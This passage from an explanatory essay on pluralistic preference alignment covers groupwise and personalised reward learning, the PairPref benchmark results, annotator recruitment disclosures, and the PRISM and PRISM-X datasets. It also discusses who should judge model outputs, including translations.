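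A system can also give different groups different answers. Suppose half the users value only the first of two answers and half value only the second. Any single answer, or fixed mix of the two, satisfies half of them on average. A system that knows each user's group can satisfy everyone.

But people belong to several groups at once, and ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid training a separate model for each combination. Their algorithm keeps one mix of answers per group, blends the mixes of all the groups a user belongs to, and adjusts them after each comparison. Each user gives only one comparison, but the algorithm has to know the user's groups. The amount of data it needs depends mostly on the size of the smallest group and little on the number of groups.

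The researchers tested it with human ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and used ratings withheld from training to measure how satisfied each group would be. With Nash learning, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28, meaning that group's best single choice or mix would have been worth 28% more to it. The new algorithm reduced this to 1.08. The evidence of a gain for chat assistants comes from a similar experiment, in which a language model simulated people's ratings of six answers to one question.

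How much grouping people helps depends on whether members of the same group share preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that distortion approaches 1, the ideal value, when nearly all of a group's members have the same favourite. If membership is unrelated to what people want, grouping does not improve the worst-case guarantee. Demographic groups are often a poor choice. Xu and Jurgens cite studies in which gender, race and political views were related to how people judged offensive language, but also others in which demographic attributes did not consistently explain annotators' differences on less socially charged tasks. Even when groups differ on average, the differences within a group may be larger.

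### Learning one person's preferences

Some methods learn about the individual instead. Low-rank methods assume that people's tastes are different mixtures of a few shared ones:

r_j(y) = w_j1 × f_1(y) + … + w_jn × f_n(y).

Each f scores the answer on one dimension, which might turn out to resemble brevity or warmth, and training fits these functions to everyone's choices. Only the weights w are specific to person j, so a few of that person's choices may be enough to estimate them.

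Variational preference learning uses a second network to summarise some of a person's past choices as a short list of numbers. The reward model takes this list as input together with the answer. Because a few choices leave a lot uncertain, the second network gives a range of plausible lists.

Both approaches require developers to record who made each choice and to collect more than one choice per person. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each annotator can be enough to work out how preferences are distributed in a population, if those preferences have a fairly simple structure. One comparison from each is not enough, because an indifferent population and a population split between opposite preferences can produce the same totals.

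Learning about a particular person usually takes longer. Suppose 55% of users prefer short answers, 45% prefer long ones, and everyone picks the type they prefer 80% of the time. After one choice of a short answer, the probability that a user prefers short ones rises from 55% to

(0.55 × 0.8) / (0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2) ≈ 83%.

After three such choices in a row, it is about 99%. The calculation is easy only because there are two types of user and one relevant difference between answers.

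Estimating each person's preferences from their own choices alone would often treat chance variation as preference. Xu and Jurgens cite studies that got the best results from partial pooling, in which each person's estimate starts near the population average and moves away from it as evidence accumulates. Those studies modelled how annotators label items, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences between chat answers.

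### Several answers, or a question

The system can also list several answers and let the user choose. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting these answers with voting rules that elect several winners, like those for choosing a committee, but they report no experiment. If the developer in the example picks two winners, A and B, everyone finds their favourite on the list. To use such a rule, the developer needs each person's ranking or several of their comparisons, because win rates alone don't show whether two popular answers appeal to the same people.

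They also suggest varying the answer. Any single answer to a controversial question leaves out some considerations, so a system that always gives the same answer always leaves out the same considerations. Random variation makes the system fairer across many users, but it doesn't help a particular user who gets an unsuitable answer.

A list takes longer to read, which defeats its purpose for someone who wants only a date. A question such as "Do you want just the date, or some background?" means the user has to send another message. Asking makes more sense when a wrong guess would waste a lot of work, as with the ambiguous request about a database server. It also relies on users knowing what they want, and on what they want being good for them.

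### Three hard cases for personalisation

A patient who has always given high ratings to reassuring answers might ask whether it matters that they took their tablets on an empty stomach. An accurate model of this patient's preferences might give the highest score to "No, that's fine", even when the leaflet warns against taking the tablets without food. More data would only make the model more certain. The system can use the patient's past ratings to decide how gently to explain the risk, but it should still give the warning.

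In the second case, the system remembers a real preference that doesn't fit the situation. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *PairPref* with 1,227 pairs of situations. The situations in each pair share a remembered preference and a request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. For example, someone who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee asks what to buy at a market. In one situation, they can afford their usual coffee. In the other, their prepaid wristband has only enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn.

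The researchers first asked eight language models to choose among four replies, then had them write their own. A model succeeded on a pair only if it handled both situations correctly. Choosing replies at random would succeed on 12.5% of pairs.

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
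| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The models were much better at recognising a suitable reply than at writing one, although the two success rates are not directly comparable. Their written replies usually followed the remembered preference regardless of the situation. Shortening the list of memories from 16 to 5 did not consistently help them choose better replies. A stricter instruction to check whether a preference applied raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate at writing suitable replies from 17.9% to 26.8%, so the wording of the instruction explains only part of the problem.

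These figures may exaggerate the problem. GPT-5.5 wrote the situations, and another language model judged the written answers. The judge counted it as a failure when Claude Opus 5 advised the coffee drinker to skip the urn and visit another shop later, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might agree with that advice. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option for each possible circumstance, although users might find such answers helpful. Two people checked 200 pairs and agreed almost perfectly on when the preference should apply, but these pairs were a revised sample, separate from those used to test the models. No users judged the answers.

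The third case is a newcomer with no history. In the calculation above, the only information about their preference is that 55% of users prefer short answers, so the system has to start with a default. Choosing that default brings back the original problem of whether A or B should come first. Demographic information is an unreliable substitute for a history, given the evidence that Xu and Jurgens review. Asking newcomers about the preference itself, such as how long they want answers to be, is more direct and requires less personal information.

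### Decisions that need one rule

Personalisation suits choices that mainly affect the person asking, such as length, format, tone or whether a reply to someone grieving should draw on their faith. Decisions about what to refuse also affect other people. If someone asks for help with a poison, their history of preferring compliant answers is no reason to help. A model personalised on refusals would be most permissive towards the users who most wanted dangerous help.

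The HH-RLHF experiment suggests keeping such rules out of a general preference score. Adding helpfulness data to the harmlessness data made the ordinary model score harmful replies above harmless ones much more often. A harmful reply can be very helpful to the person who asks for it, and a single score lets this outweigh the harm. The model trained only on harmlessness data was no better than guessing at recognising helpful replies, so the developer needs both judgements. The developer can first exclude prohibited answers with a separate rule, then use preferences to choose among the rest.

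Factual accuracy also needs one standard for all users. A translation can use simpler words for one reader than for another, as long as it keeps the "not" in the warning about an empty stomach.

Someone still has to set a common rule about refusals, and people will disagree about what a system should refuse. Xu and colleagues compare such decisions to court rulings, in which a majority vote produces one binding judgment but the court also publishes the dissenting opinions. A developer could likewise record who objected to a rule and why, and use those objections when revising it.

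## Whose preferences are recorded

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant whether abortion is wrong. One possible reply takes a position, another explains the main views without choosing between them, and a third declines to give an opinion. An annotator picks one of the three, but other people have already influenced that choice, and someone else decides afterwards how much it counts. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed what developers have published about this process. Two projects from 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant, illustrate the stages:

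1. Someone writes the guidelines. OpenAI's form asked annotators to note whether an answer expressed a moral judgement, which may have put them off the first reply. Anthropic let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.
2. Someone chooses the annotators. OpenAI favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better. An applicant who found the third reply evasive would have scored lower if the researchers thought it prudent.
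3. Someone writes the prompts. Most of InstructGPT's came from OpenAI's customers, while Anthropic's annotators wrote their own. If nobody asks about abortion, the dataset contains no judgements of how to answer.
4. The annotators compare the replies.
5. Someone filters and weights the results. Anthropic left out ties and comparisons in which the annotator expressed only the weakest preference. If seven annotators barely preferred the second reply and three strongly preferred the first, this filter would turn a majority for the second into a unanimous vote for the first. Anthropic also adjusted the balance between its helpfulness and harmlessness data, and more weight on harmlessness would probably favour the third reply.

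Chalkidis concludes that in every project the development team most likely set the objectives on the company's behalf, although about half the teams never state this. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in 2022 that InstructGPT followed the preferences of a specific group of people, not "human values" in general.

### What developers disclose about annotators

InstructGPT had about 40 annotators. The table compares them with the people who worked on Anthropic's assistant, using the details that Chalkidis collected.

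| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's early assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Upwork and Scale AI | Amazon's Mechanical Turk, later Upwork |
| Selection | Agreement with the researchers and skill at spotting sensitive content | The most prolific workers, with no test of agreement |
| Location | 53% Southeast Asia, 17% United States | All in the United States |
| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or younger |
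| University degree | 90% | More than 70% |

Few companies have published this much since. Chalkidis examined documents up to August 2025 for the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen model families. Only early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama came with detailed information about preference training.

Xu and colleagues cite this survey for the claim that major developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. The date is right for reporting on backgrounds, since the survey's summary gives demographic details only for the two projects in the table. It is slightly early for reporting on training, because Meta still explained in 2023 how it had prepared annotators for Llama 2.

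Commercial secrecy is one likely reason for the decline. Chalkidis also suggests that developers now write more about reasoning and agents, have little new to report about human feedback, and rely more on feedback from AI models. The 2026 reports on Rufus-Air and DeepSeek-V4 fit the last explanation. But people's choices can still influence a model through a judge trained on public data, as they do at NVIDIA. To know whose preferences such a judge reflects, one has to find out who contributed to that data.

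### The PRISM dataset

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is unusual in linking each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. The researchers recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Samples of about 300 each from Britain and the United States roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. To stop Europeans from dominating the rest of the sample, the researchers ran 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar share. The participants came from 75 countries and lived in 38.

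Participants first described their background, their values and how they thought an AI system should behave. Each then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so the 68,371 ratings reflect their own standards.

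Group membership partly predicted what people talked about. The researchers tested many links between demographic traits and topics, and 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. But people from different backgrounds often asked similar questions. In one cluster of nearly identical questions, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People who asked the same question still differed in which answers they preferred.

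The models' ranking also depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 participants produced noticeably different rankings, so when groups are small, some of these differences are due to chance rather than regional taste. Subject matter affected the ranking too, since Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in those that could be about anything.

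The researchers then simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels of 10 to 100 people, took the model each panel rated highest, and measured how well it suited the wider population. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a worse model. In the American data, models chosen by panels of 100 men suited the population less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. Models chosen by panels of 100 white people appeared to suit the population as a whole better than those chosen by representative panels, but they suited non-white people worse, which the overall average would not show.

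No panel could have satisfied everyone. Americans picked the most popular model's answer at most 45% of the time when they saw it beside answers from three other models.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, ran a larger test with 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. Participants talked to two anonymous models at once on a subject of their choice and then compared them. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came second among British people aged 18 to 34 but tenth among those aged 55 and over.

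All three researchers work at Prolific, which recruited the participants and benefits commercially if customers believe samples matter. Ranks can also exaggerate differences, because many of the 28 models were too close to tell apart and a few votes could move them several places. Some of the difference between age groups may come from what people chose to talk about.

### Groups and individuals

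A difference between two groups can reveal little about any one person. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) gives examples from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. People's political views explain about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles and only about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks.

To see what 10% means, imagine two groups of equal size whose average scores differ by d, with a standard deviation of s inside each group. The share of variation that group membership explains is

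(d²/4) / (d²/4 + s²).

For this to equal 10%, d must be about two-thirds of s. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher-scoring group will then outscore a random member of the other group 68% of the time. At 1.5%, this happens 57% of the time, which is close to chance. The scores here measure attitudes, but the same formula applies to ratings of chat answers.

Language models exaggerate differences between groups when they simulate survey respondents. In their answers, political views appeared to explain 60–69% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles. A developer who replaced annotators with simulated members of each group could therefore end up training on stereotypes.

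*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps a model to have information about the person using it. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants came back to compare four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The first was generic, and the second received a written description of the participant with each request. The researchers trained the third on everyone's PRISM ratings with DPO. They trained the fourth on the same ratings, but also learned a separate set of numbers for each participant.

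| Version of Llama | Chosen as best first answer | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | 306 |
| With a description of the participant | 17.7% | 262 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | 355 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings, adapted to the individual | 31.8% | 355 |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled ratings. Adapting to the individual added 3.3 percentage points, which was not quite significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and about 1.5 points on a later 100-point rating. Each participant had rated only a few conversations, which may have been too few for the model to learn that person's preferences, so the small gain doesn't show that people want nearly the same thing.

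The results for written descriptions are harder to interpret because the descriptions led to shorter answers, and participants liked longer ones. Descriptions limited to facts such as age, gender and employment received an average rating of 52 out of 100, compared with 59 for those that also summarised the participant's past conversations and choices.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o predict each participant's favourite version from their demographics and their own account of their values. Even when given the participant's real conversations, GPT-4o picked the right version only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own rankings and ratings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. Yet GPT-4o's combined predictions almost exactly matched the versions' overall popularity, so a simulation can be accurate about a population while being wrong about most of the people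 in it.

### Why a balanced sample is not a group's opinion

A developer might recruit 100 annotators in proportion to the census, so that a minority making up 10% of the population has ten places. If 60% of that minority prefer the second reply about abortion, there is still a 17% chance that most of the ten will prefer another reply and a 20% chance they will split evenly. If the developer then takes a majority vote of all 100, the other 90 can outvote the ten even when the ten all agree.

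Members of the same group also disagree a good deal. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked people in the United States and Germany to judge how toxic answers were. Agreement within groups, measured by alpha, was 0.44 among Black participants, 0.35 among white participants, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, so no single annotator could have represented the rest of their group.

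The people who take part may also differ from the rest of their group. PRISM's participants all spoke English and did paid work online, and 94% of those classed as Middle Eastern came from Israel. Xu and colleagues recommend methods from survey research, such as defining the target population, setting quotas, recruiting through several channels and reweighting the results. If a group should have ten places but fills only five, the developer can count each of its members twice. But if all five are graduates, reweighting won't add the views of non-graduates.

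A set of private ratings differs from a position people reached together. Kirk and colleagues point out that a group might come to a different conclusion if its members could discuss the question.

### Training on different groups' judgements

Ali and colleagues also tested whether the finished model differs depending on whose judgements it learns from. Their 1,095 participants each rated five answers to prompts about gender. Men judged the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants judged them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model for ordered categories, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the five-point scale.

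The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on white instead of Black participants' ratings raised the same score by 4.7 points. Training on women's ratings instead of men's improved the toxicity score by 3.4 points.

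This is good evidence that the choice of annotators can change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that one group's ratings made the models better, because GPT-4o-mini scored the results. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if groups disagree about what is toxic, its scores may match one group's judgements more closely than another's. The researchers report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes did. They consider such technical choices more influential than the choice of group, but the 53% is a relative reduction and the difference between groups is in percentage points, so the two are hard to compare.

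The experiment used small models and prompts on one subject, so it can't show which groups a commercial assistant favours. Zhang and colleagues' survey for Community Alignment doesn't settle the question either, because it did not separate how preference training and the text models had learned from each affected their values.

Even less information is available about languages and dialects. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic reported adding some non-English feedback for Claude 2 but did not say how much. PRISM is 99% English and doesn't record which varieties of English its participants used. A developer who trained a model on it could not tell from the data whether the model had become better at answering Americans than at answering speakers of Nigerian or Indian English.

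### Who judges a translation

Whether a machine translation appears to match a human one can depend on who judges it. *Using Model Disagreement to Identify Unstable Regions in MT Evaluation* (Iakivchuk, 2026) describes a large 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues in which professional translators who marked errors clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Crowd workers' scores did not show this preference and ranked the systems quite differently. However, the crowd workers judged sentences without the surrounding document, so the task differed as well as the people. The study supports using professionals with full context, but doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from their expertise.

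Professionals also disagree about how serious an error is. Iakivchuk, who works at the translation company Smartling, studied 34,192 machine-translated segments that professionals had labelled as having no error, a minor one or a major one. He trained GPT-4o to predict these labels, then split new segments by whether it had predicted their labels correctly. A second model, trained on the segments the first model got right, correctly labelled 91% of unseen segments of that kind but only 21% of those the first model got wrong. A third model, trained on the segments the first model got wrong, correctly labelled 53% of unseen segments of that kind but only 15% of those the first model got right.

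Iakivchuk argues that professionals were following incompatible ideas of severity. This may be true, but accidental mislabeling could produce the same pattern. If everyone followed one rule but sometimes entered the wrong label by accident, the first model would learn the rule, and the segments it got "wrong" would be those with accidental labels. A model trained on these segments would learn to break the rule and fail on all the others. Asking the same professionals to label the segments again would help to distinguish the two explanations.

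A translation is for its readers, but their ratings are hard to use, as eBay found with its star ratings. Readers can still judge some things better than a professional can, such as whether instructions are easy to follow. A developer could ask readers to carry out the instructions in a translated leaflet and ask a bilingual professional to check that the translation hasn't dropped a "not".

Translators have to make some choices that the original text doesn't determine. English "you" can become *du* or the more formal *Sie* in German. "The patient" has to become *der Patient* or *die Patientin* unless the translator uses an inclusive form, as the speaker in the first section did when she called herself a "PatientInnenanwältin". A translator into Portuguese has to choose between the Brazilian and European varieties.

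In commercial translation, the customer who orders the text usually makes these choices. Iakivchuk's data, for example, include a level of formality and a list of approved terms for each segment, with Brazilian and European Portuguese as separate targets. An evaluator can then mark *du* as an error where the customer asked for *Sie*, even if the reader would have preferred *du*. If nobody specifies a choice, the annotators make it, perhaps without noticing. A mostly Brazilian group of annotators would probably prefer Brazilian wording, and a metric fitted to their scores could then penalise good European Portuguese.

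### Who should count

Developers could let the people who already use the system decide. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, such as what counts as toxic or what belongs in a summary, the training data should represent those users. They recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted annotators to agree on how violent television programmes were, and ended up with a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series, which few viewers would have done.

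The group of people who use a system changes quickly. Among returning PRISM participants, the share who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% in 2023 to 2.1% in 2025. Collecting preferences only from users in 2023 would have left out many people who soon became users. It would also leave out people who never use the system but are harmed by what others do with it.

That is a reason to consult everyone affected. Kirk and colleagues regard taking part as a matter of justice, and they warn that what one person prefers may harm another. But nobody has a list of the people a chat assistant affects, and even PRISM reached only English speakers who work online. It is also not obvious that everyone affected should count equally. Someone deciding whether to end a pregnancy has more at stake in a reply about abortion than someone who only has an opinion on the subject.

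Experts are the best people to ask when an answer can be factually wrong. Unlike most users, a doctor can tell whether a reply about abortion describes the medical risks correctly, but medical training doesn't settle whether abortion is wrong. Someone also has to choose the experts. Anthropic's researchers suggested in 2022 that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could oversee such decisions. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it admitted that its way of finding outside researchers probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

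The remaining option is to let a group of ordinary people study a question, hear one another's objections and then agree on rules. This suits decisions about refusals, where the same rule applies to everyone and first reactions may change after discussion. Chalkidis reports that, in one experiment, a model trained on principles written with public input was less socially biased in many respects than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and engaged more readily with contentious topics.

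But public assemblies are expensive, and confident speakers can dominate them. Xu and colleagues point to an AI mediator that helped small groups find common ground by drafting statements from their written views. Chalkidis objects that this treats democracy as a logistical problem and leaves control with the companies that build the technology. As of 2025, the survey had found no major developer using public deliberation in its mainstream models. A developer that did could still disregard the result unless it had committed in advance to following it.
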